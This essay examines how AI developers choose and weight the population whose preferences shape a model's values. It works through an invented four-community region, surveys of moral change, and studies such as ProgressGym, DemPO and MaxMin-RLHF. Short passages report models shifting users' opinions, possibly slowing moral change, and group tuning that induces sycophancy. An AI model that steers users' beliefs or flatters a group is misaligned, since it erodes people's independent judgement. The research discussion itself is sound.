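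Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account from an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, explains why the boundary is drawn around people now alive. It excludes the dead because everyone alive is a simple group that people could agree on, and because the living can still choose to honour the dead. It includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, although they have no political power either. This is partly because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, and partly because these groups will be present in the future that the AI shapes.

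That last reason applies equally to a child born next year. Only the appeal to simplicity and present politics excludes the child, and a reader disputes that appeal in a comment on the page. The reader imagines a rich woman who wants weight to follow influence and a mother of many children who wants weight for future generations, and doubts that one share for each living person is the obvious compromise between them.

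The boundary might not matter if the extrapolation worked well enough to carry people past their moral blind spots, because the living would then presumably reach conclusions that their descendants could accept. Yudkowsky hopes it would reveal modern practices that later people will regard as we regard slavery. But no developer can perform the extrapolation. An ordinary survey records what people think before any of this reflection, so a dataset that includes only the living has the same boundary as Yudkowsky's proposal without the extrapolation that could compensate for it.

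### Stand-ins for future people

Baum suggests measurement by proxy, in which an available person describes the views of someone who is unavailable. The developer must then choose the proxies.

Younger people are the obvious proxies for future users, since they will make up more of the public in 30 years. They would be good proxies if people formed their moral views early and kept them, but people sometimes change their views later. The sociologist Dawn Baunach found in 2012 that most of the rise in American support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds rather than from younger generations replacing older ones. A poll of young people in 1988 would have missed most of that rise.

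Trustees are officials who speak for later generations. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016. The first one opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019, partly because of its cost. Israel let a similar office lapse, and Hungary reduced its own to a deputy's post, so the role depends on the goodwill of present voters. These offices mostly defend interests, such as clean water and sound public finances, and we can't tell from their record whether a trustee's moral opinions would match those of the people represented.

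In Japan, researchers have asked people to deliberate as if they lived in the future. In a 2017 experiment by the economist Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, groups of three chose between a larger payment for themselves and an option that left more for the next group. When one member was assigned to represent later groups, 60% of groups chose the second option, compared with 28% of groups without such a member. The role evidently makes people more generous to their successors, but it doesn't give them knowledge of what those successors will believe, and someone playing a citizen of 2060 may present their own hopes as the views of future people.

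Of these proxies, only young people can be checked against old surveys, by comparing their answers with those the whole public gave decades later. A developer who wants to use young people as a proxy should run this check separately for each kind of question.

### Present users who change their minds

The General Social Survey, which has been conducted in the United States since 1972, shows that some moral attitudes can change much more than others. In 1973, roughly 70% of respondents said that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong, and about as many said the same of a married person having sex with someone other than their spouse. By 2018, fewer than 40% said same-sex relations were always wrong, while about 75% still said so of adultery.

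No one could have told from the 1973 percentages which view would collapse and which would last. The trend was misleading too, because disapproval of same-sex relations rose to more than 75% in the 1980s. A straight line through the 1973 and 1988 answers would have predicted well over 80% for 2018.

### Whether models slow moral change

A model may also affect how fast views change. Suppose 60% of a population holds some view, and each year 5% of those who hold it would give it up. The view loses its majority in the fourth year. If a chatbot trained on the old majority persuades half of the people who would have given up the view to keep it, the view holds its majority until the eighth year. New surveys wouldn't expose the problem, because everyone would be answering sincerely. This differs from the loop in which dissatisfied users leave, because here they stay and come to agree.

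In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to study such effects with language models. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and tuned a small and a large version of Llama 3 on each century, producing 18 models to stand in for the people of those times. They scored each model on 19 dimensions of morality, using about 5,100 questions. A separate AI then learned from the stand-ins' preferences, century by century. Its three tasks were to keep up with their values, to anticipate later values, and to avoid holding back moral change when its own replies influenced the stand-ins.

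The team compared retraining the AI on current preferences at every step with training it on forecast preferences. The forecasts extended past changes either along a straight line one century ahead or along a curve two centuries ahead.

Neither retraining on current values nor forecasting was consistently better. With direct preference optimization, retraining came slightly closer to the values of later centuries than the curved forecast did, scoring 31.7 against 30.1. With RLHF, the curved forecast came closer, scoring 29.5 against 23.3. The straight-line forecast never scored best. In the task with mutual influence, the curved forecast scored best under direct preference optimization, but forecasting under RLHF damaged the models so badly that they stopped following instructions.

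Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, which seems right because more than 99% of the texts were in English and the stand-ins reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The scoring also rewards an AI for resembling later centuries, so it counts any later change as progress, and an AI that correctly predicted the Europe of the 1930s from the Europe of 1900 would have scored well.

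Experiments with people give better evidence that models influence opinion. In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, which *ProgressGym* cites, about 1,500 people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side wrote more in favour of that side and leaned towards it in a survey afterwards. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot later tested whether a bias can pass from people to an AI and back to people. Their participants judged groups of faces to be more sad than happy 53% of the time, an AI trained on those judgements did so 65% of the time, and new participants who worked with the AI moved from about 50% to 56%. The AI had enlarged a small bias and passed it on, though judgements about faces are very different from moral convictions.

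*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by ProgressGym lead Tianyi Qiu and other colleagues, looked for the loop in records of real conversations with ChatGPT. What users wrote suddenly became less varied after new versions of the model appeared, and stayed less varied. That fits the hypothesis, but new versions may also attract different users with different tasks, and less varied conversations needn't mean less varied beliefs. There is good evidence that models can shift opinions, but so far little direct evidence that they have slowed a moral change in any society.

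### Dates, schedules and forecasts

The easiest remedy is to date every answer and keep the old ones when new ones arrive. PLURAL's respondents answered between 2017 and 2022, though the dataset looks like it is from 2026. A developer who knows the dates can check whether opinion on a question has changed since.

Taking new samples on a fixed schedule goes further. Suppose A gains 30 users a month, going from 100 to 400 in ten months, and the majority answer to question 1 changes after two months. A developer who sampled only at the start has the wrong majority for the other eight months. One who samples every six months has it wrong for four months, and one who samples every three months has it wrong for one. More frequent sampling soon stops helping, because at three months the true majority is only 51.8% and a sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five points.

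The developer can update the weights every month from usage records, at almost no cost, and apply them to existing answers, while repeating the interviews every year or two. In this example, that would track the change exactly. To see whether using the model is itself changing opinions, the developer should also interview people who don't use it and compare the trends. The comparison is imperfect because non-users are often older or poorer, and it gets harder as fewer of them remain.

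Projecting weights forward makes sense over the period a model will be in service. If the developer expects A to have 250 users halfway through that period, using 250 is more accurate than using 100. The developer could still influence the result by choosing the date, so it should announce the date in advance.

Projecting opinions, by contrast, may amount to choosing values. Somebody has to decide which years to draw the trend from and which changes to follow, and the American data from the 1980s show how much depends on the choice of years. Arbital points out that not every change is an improvement, and that the AI would affect the future it was predicting. If a developer forecasts that A's young people will put careers first and trains the model to advise accordingly, the advice helps the forecast come true.

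Training on today's answers is also a forecast, namely that nothing will change, and it too can fulfil itself. This is a good reason to resample. But today's answers came from real people, and the developer can say who they were. A developer who uses forecast answers can't claim to represent anyone, because nobody has given those answers.

### How the four baselines age

The next table shows the share of yes answers to question 1 after three separate changes. For the last row, the reasonable-views filter removes everyone who answered yes to question 2 from a headcount.

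| Baseline | Today | A's users rise to 400 | A's population and users both double | Yes in A falls from 80% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the region | 62.4% | 62.4% | 69.0% | 44.4% |
| Users | 45.5% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Traditions counted equally | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Reasonable views only | 57.4% | 57.4% | 64.8% | 42.7% |

A user baseline goes out of date fastest when the product is growing, because adoption can change who the users are within months. It is also the easiest baseline to update, since the company already has the records. A headcount goes out of date slowly and predictably, because births take decades to change a population, and it already includes the people who will sign up later.

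Giving each tradition equal weight ignores population growth. This keeps the result stable, but a community could double in size without its members gaining any influence. The list of traditions still goes out of date as new movements appear and old ones split or die out, and no census records when a movement has become a tradition.

Who passes the filter depends on its developer's idea of what is reasonable, which later generations may reject, and on opinion about the question used to exclude people. If support for the dismissals in A fell from 40% to 10%, 180 more people in A would pass. The figure for question 1 would then rise from 57.4% to 61.8%, although nobody had changed their mind about supporting parents.

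## Combining baselines and building them into training

A developer who has chosen a reference population can build it into a model by selecting contributors who match it, by weighting the answers of the available contributors, or by changing the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. In the invented region, a developer with too many answers from B could discard some, give each one less weight, or have the training procedure measure how badly the model serves each community and correct for it.

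### A panel chosen by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared selection with weighting. Their method, DemPO, imitates citizens' assemblies, whose organisers draw members by lottery under quotas that keep the assembly similar to the public. The pool was the 1,394 people in PRISM who supplied usable comparisons, and the target population was US adults.

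The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population, so a category with 20% of American adults needed between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel the pool could fill under these limits had 145 people.

Many panels of 145 satisfy the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN sets the probability of choosing each panel. It makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Raters who share all seven attributes get the same chance.

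Training then minimises a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts people's choices. Write L_i for the average loss over all the comparisons from rater i. Because it is an average, someone who supplied 80 comparisons counts no more than someone who supplied 20. The "hard panel" method draws one panel S and ignores everybody else:

L_hard = (1/145) × Σ_(i in S) L_i

The "soft panel" method keeps all the raters and weights each by π_i, their chance of selection:

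L_soft = (1/145) × Σ_i π_i × L_i

Rater i appears in a fraction π_i of the panels that the lottery might draw, so the average of L_hard over all possible panels is exactly L_soft.

Sana and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization and tested them against the 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had produced for *Collective Constitutional AI*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked five models' answers to each question five times, for a total of 15,000 rankings. In the table, a model scores 4 for each first place and 0 for each last place.

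| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

The hard-panel model beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of their pairings and the model trained on PRISM's US sample in 57.6%. The soft-panel model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0% (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). Five other ways of combining the rankings gave the same order, as did smaller Llama models with one and three billion parameters. The soft panel's lead over unweighted training was 0.038 points in the smallest model and 0.076 in the largest.

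The hard panel did much better than the soft one, which is odd because their losses agree on average. This may be luck, because the researchers drew and trained on a single panel. Repetition may also explain it. Every model received the same number of training steps, so the hard-panel model trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times, while the models that used all the raters trained on each comparison twice. Sana and colleagues noticed that the smaller datasets changed the model more, and retrained those versions for fewer steps. The models' ranking stayed the same and the gaps between them shrank a little, but the hard-panel model still trained on each comparison about 12 times. A model trained on 145 raters picked without quotas would help separate the effect of the quotas from that of a small dataset, but none of the five ranked models was trained this way.

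The soft panel is a cleaner test because it used the same comparisons as the unweighted model. Its gain was two points above chance, and some of that may come from giving each rater equal weight, which the unweighted model didn't do.

### What a demographic match shows about values

Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States, with 27 in the United Kingdom and the rest elsewhere. The researchers kept the foreign raters because the quotas would have been hard to fill without them, and list their inclusion among the study's limitations.

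A married Protestant nurse of 45 in Leeds can count toward the same quotas as one in Ohio. The two may well agree about kindness to patients but disagree about guns or who should pay for the hospital. The quotas also apply to one attribute at a time, so they don't control combinations such as age and religion.

The model trained on PRISM's US sample came second to one whose raters were mostly not American. That would be surprising if the test measured closeness to distinctively American values. Principles that most Americans support probably have broad support in Britain too, and a model could also rank higher by writing clearer answers. The result suggests that the choice of raters affects the model, but it is weak evidence that matching seven attributes captures a country's values.

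### Models trained on different people's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of contributors more directly, by tuning models on one group's ratings at a time. Its 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

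The team then tuned seven models on equal amounts of data from each group. Models tuned on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those tuned on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants'. These differences of three to five percentage points were small but consistent across the models.

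These results don't show that one group has better values. The groups whose ratings produced higher scores had rated more strictly, which gives a model more to correct. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, also scored the results. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if its scores for emotional awareness are closer to those white liberals would give, models tuned on white liberals' ratings would score higher for that reason alone. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so gender or race is a poor guide to any one person's ratings.

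How the team combined conflicting ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings of each response, and by 0.158 when they took the majority's. The difference between keeping every rating and taking the majority's is more than twice the difference between using women's and men's ratings. Averaging leaves one figure per response, as majority voting does, yet it reduced toxicity by more, so the larger number of ratings can't be the whole explanation. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by 0.039, but that rule discards most of the data, since raters disagreed in about 85% of cases.

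A developer who keeps each annotator's answers can also change the reference population later. Coyne describes jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that models each annotator separately. The developer can then choose which people determine the result, and in what proportions.

### A floor of rights under the weights

DemPO targets a single population, but a developer can also combine several baselines. One combination sets a floor of protected rights, a short list of things the model will not help do to anybody, and uses population weights for everything else. In the invented region, this works like the filter on actions. The model refuses to help with the dismissals under any baseline, while the data and the figures for question 1, about supporting parents, do not change.

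A developer might instead hope to protect people by adjusting the weights. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that a similar approach can work for a related problem, where the budget for collecting preference labels is fixed and the labels must represent each group with a minimum accuracy. If the budget can meet all the minimums at once, there is some set of group weights under which an allocation that meets them is one of the best available. Without such weights, maximising average accuracy can leave a group below its minimum.

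Rights are harder to protect this way because opinion can change. If everyone in A came to favour the dismissals, the dismissals would have 62.6% support in a headcount. To keep support below half, the developer would have to cut A's weight from 60% to about 46.5%. Unlike a floor, that would also lower the figure for question 1, from 62.4% to 56.5%, even though the developer did not object to A's views on parents.

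The floor has to be short if the population is still to have a say. Each protection added to it leaves one less question for the population to decide, and with enough of them the weights affect only matters of taste. Somebody still has to choose the protections, so the dispute over what counts as reasonable returns, though it covers fewer questions.

### A different population for each kind of question

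Coyne proposes dividing annotation by kind of judgement and giving each kind its own pipeline, with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining answers. The right pipeline depends on whether annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or exercise authority.

| Task | Example | Annotators' role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence | No right answer exists, and the product is the company's |
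| Political controversy | Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Authority | Declining raises a question of democratic legitimacy |
| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence of people's views | The community sets the standard |
| Factual accuracy | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Evidence of the facts | A right answer exists, and designers know it no better than annotators |

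Each row calls for different people. For style, the company can ask staff who share its taste. The election question needs a representative sample of the public, offensiveness needs members of the community concerned, and the dose needs people who know about medicines. Coyne thinks pooling them all and adjusting the weights afterwards wouldn't work, because the problem starts with whom the developer recruits and what it asks them. Separate pipelines take more computing power, but Coyne cites some evidence that annotating aspects of a response separately works better than asking for one overall judgement.

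The proposal depends on sorting questions correctly, and the election example shows how hard that can be. Joe Biden won the 2020 election, so the question seems factual, like one about the dose of a medicine. Coyne acknowledges in the table that there is an objective fact but still assigns the question to a representative panel, because the panel decides only whether the model should state the fact or decline to answer. The distinction is sound, but if the panel votes to decline, a user who asks who won still doesn't get an answer. The rule would also give people a reason to dispute facts, since a party that lost an election could move the result from the factual pipeline to the political one by denying it loudly enough.

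The answer to question 2 depends on how the developer classifies it. A developer who treats the dismissals as a matter of community standards will ask A, where 40% approve. One who treats them as a regional political question will ask the whole region, where 26.6% approve. One who thinks they concern a protected right won't put the question to a vote. People will disagree about which classification is right.

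Coyne leaves open how much weight each pipeline should get when their results conflict, such as when an inoffensive answer is also less accurate. He suggests asking whether designers, evidence or a representative body should settle these conflicts. That question is sensible, but it has to be answered before any pipeline exists, so a pipeline can't be used to answer it.

### Local versions and shared defaults

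A developer can also use a local population for a version of the system that serves one place, and a wider population for the defaults everywhere else. A version for B's schools would start from B's 30% on question 1, while a chatbot that doesn't know where its user lives would start from the region's 62.4%. This gives most people advice closer to what their neighbours think, and it limits how much A's size affects what people in B hear.

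The version for B's schools should use the local population only for replies that mostly affect people in B. If a school in B asks how to assess a pupil whose family lives in A, people in A have a stake in the answer. The floor of rights should apply in every local version, or the dismissals would be allowed wherever local support was high enough. The local version should also account for minorities in B, because the views of a family that moves there from D will be even rarer in the local data than in the regional data.

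Ding and colleagues account for local purposes differently. Their method lets a developer give more weight to people who matter especially for an application. For a teaching assistant, these might be pupils who prefer guiding questions to short answers. The method keeps this priority separate from the priority for people whose preferences are poorly recorded in the data, since these may be different people.

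A model trained on local data may reflect local values only weakly. PLURAL's five national copies kept only about 18% of the differences between their countries. A and B's answers to question 1 are 50 points apart, so if the same happened to their versions, the two models would be only about nine points apart.

Tuning a model for a group can also have unintended effects. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tested three ways of adapting a model to a group, each on 52 model-group pairs. Supervised fine-tuning made replies less indirect in all 52 pairs, direct preference optimization in 48% of them, and a prompt alone in 67%. Two towns that supplied the same answers could therefore receive chatbots with different manners because their developers used different training methods.

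### Splitting the difference

A developer who can't decide between baselines can hedge by averaging them. On question 1, the share answering yes is 45.5% among users, 62.4% by world headcount and 68.2% when traditions are weighted equally. The average of the user and tradition figures is 56.9%, which is within 11.4 points of all three. A developer who chose the user baseline when the tradition baseline was the right one would be off by 22.7 points.

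The same mixture works less well on question 2, where users give the lowest figure, 14.5%, and the headcount gives the highest, 26.6%. Averaging users with traditions gives 18.3%, which is 8.3 points from the headcount. Averaging users with the headcount would come within 6.1 points of all three baselines. The best hedge therefore differs between questions, so a developer who wants one set of weights for the whole dataset has to accept a worse hedge on some questions.

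The average also amounts to a set of weights that nobody would propose on principle. A gets 29.2%, B 44.1%, C 9.5% and D 17.3%, so D's ten people count for more than C's 90. Hedging between proportions also doesn't protect anyone from majority rule. With 56.9% saying yes, a model that follows the majority will give users advice that most of them reject.

Hedging suits questions on which a middle position is tolerable. It makes no sense for the dismissals, where averaging the headcount with a reasonable-views baseline would make the model endorse persecution in 13% of its replies instead of 27%. Someone can also shift the result of a hedge by adding an extreme baseline. For example, including the count of paying subscribers, which gave 35%, would lower the midpoint on question 1 to 51.6%.

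### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group training also tries to keep the largest error as small as possible, but across groups of people instead of baselines. Hashimoto and colleagues used a version of it for speech and text systems in 2018, and two papers from 2024 applied it to preference training for language models.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) first shows how ordinary training fails a minority. A single reward model was trained on the choices of simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. With equal numbers, it predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 48.8%, and at ten to one it was 42%, worse than guessing. Accuracy for the larger group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. The paper also proves that there is a minimum gap between the shared model and the best model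 for a group. This minimum grows as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

Their remedy is based on a rule from social choice theory, that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Software groups the annotators into clusters by their choices and trains a reward model for each cluster. At every step, the chatbot is trained on the reward model of the cluster it currently serves worst. In one test, a chatbot trained this way beat the untuned model in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. A chatbot trained on a single reward model, with the first group outnumbering the second ten to one, scored 55.1% and 45.1%. It is encouraging that the majority gave up nothing in that case. But the researchers used GPT-4 both to simulate the annotators and to judge the results, on only 50 prompts. They had also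 built the data from two groups and set the software to find two clusters.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, dispensed with the reward models. Their training procedure looks for the model that minimises

max_g L_g

where L_g is the average loss for group g. In practice, it minimises Σ_g α_g × L_g and keeps changing the weights α_g. Each time it sees an example from a group, it raises that group's weight by more if the loss is larger, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. A group that the model keeps serving badly thus gains influence until the model improves.

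The team tried this with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The losses became more even, and the worst-served country did better than under ordinary training. The researchers told the model which country each question concerned, so it could learn a separate answer for each country instead of one that suited everyone. The method protected countries from one another's opinions, but it gave minorities within a country no influence because the researchers took each country's most popular answer as the correct one.

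Ramesh and colleagues warn that this objective can be too cautious and may lower average performance, and they suggest a parameter that balances it against average performance. Ding and colleagues use a similar parameter to decide whose preferences to collect directly when a language model guesses the rest. One setting maximises average accuracy, and lower settings favour people whose preferences the model guesses badly. In tests with synthetic preferences, collecting 20% of the answers closed 75 to 86% of the gap between a chatbot trained only on guesses and one trained only on correct answers. They also prove that the chosen population weights usually stop affecting the result once the priority for badly served people is strong enough, assuming that only one allocation is best for the worst-served person. A developer who adopts a strict worst-group objective has therefore replaced the reference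 population.

Other successors address particular weaknesses. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) learns what groups have in common as well as what separates them, and reports better results than MaxMin-RLHF for minorities, especially very small ones. *MixDPO* (2026) allows the strength of preferences to vary and finds that overall scores can hide differences between subgroups, because the most frequent comparisons dominate those scores. *TPO* (2026) points out that worst-group methods usually treat each group's preferences as fixed and so miss changes within the group. For example, protecting A as a whole may not help its newest users if they differ from its early ones.

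### Who counts as a group

All of these methods need a list of groups or a rule for finding them. Suppose the chatbot says yes to question 1 at the same rate for everybody in the invented region, and the rate is chosen to keep the largest distance from any group's own figure as small as possible. That rate is halfway between the highest and lowest group figures. Real training minimises a loss, which is more complicated.

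| Groups | Most extreme figures | Best share of yes replies |
|---|---|---|
| The four communities | B 30%, D 90% | 60.0% |
| The three traditions | B with C 34.6%, D 90% | 62.3% |
| A and D merged; B; C | B 30%, A with D 80.2% | 55.1% |
| Each person a group | 0%, 100% | 50.0% |

Population doesn't affect these figures. With four communities, D's ten people and B's 300 together determine the result, and the figure for A's 600 people could change to 70% or 85% without affecting it.

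One advantage of the method over giving each tradition equal weight is that a group can't gain influence just by dividing. If A splits into two halves that think alike, the result stays at 60%. But a group can gain influence by dividing along lines of opinion. If 300 people in A who all say yes declare themselves a separate group, the other 300 stand at 60% yes, the highest figure rises to 100%, and the best share becomes 65%.

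Using the four communities as the groups gives 22.5% on question 2, halfway between B's 5% and A's 40%. If the 240 people in A who favour the dismissals count as a separate group, the result is 50%. A procedure for finding badly served minorities does not distinguish those people from D's ten members, because it measures only how far the result is from what each group wants. A floor of rights therefore has to be in place before the procedure is applied.

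Letting software find the groups doesn't remove the problem. *A-IPO* (2025) notes that GDPO, another group-based method, relies heavily on dividing people correctly, and Chakraborty and colleagues had to set the number of clusters. Because Ramesh and colleagues defend their work as fair to every group, Coyne reads it as treating annotators as an authority. That defence works best for groups that people recognise. A Nigerian can object to how a model treats Nigerians, but people whom software has grouped by their ratings don't know that their group exists, so they can't ask for better treatment or choose someone to speak for them.

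### What to record

Datasheets, a form of documentation that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, already include questions about whether a dataset is a sample from a larger set and whether it represents that set. For value data, the answer should include at least the population, units, weights, exclusions and date. DemPO's hard panel can serve as an example.

| Item | What to state | DemPO's hard panel |
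|---|---|---|
| Population | Whom the data should mirror, and by which traits | US adults, by seven attributes; 89 of the 145 members took part from other countries |
| Units | People, countries, messages or traditions | People, however many comparisons each supplied |
| Weights | Intended and actual shares | Equal for all members; no category with a quota misses its target by more than 4.4 points |
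| Exclusions | Who couldn't take part, and what the developer removed | People who don't speak English; raters without usable comparisons |
| Date | When people answered, and when the population figures date from | Conversations from late 2023; targets from about 2020 |

A label such as "representative of the United States" would leave out the most important fact in the first row. The units matter as much, since PRISM's raters supplied different numbers of comparisons. The record should also give the reason for any exclusions and the number removed from each community. If the developer combines baselines, it should give the weights for each kind of question and the rule for sorting questions into kinds. For a worst-group method, it should list the groups and their weights at the end of training, which may differ greatly from the starting weights.

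The fullest record would include every contributor's answers and traits, so that others could apply a different baseline to the same data. But Sana and colleagues warn that collecting such traits creates privacy risks. In a community of ten, age and marital status may be enough to identify someone, so a developer should publish D's weight and overall results but ask D's members before releasing anything more.
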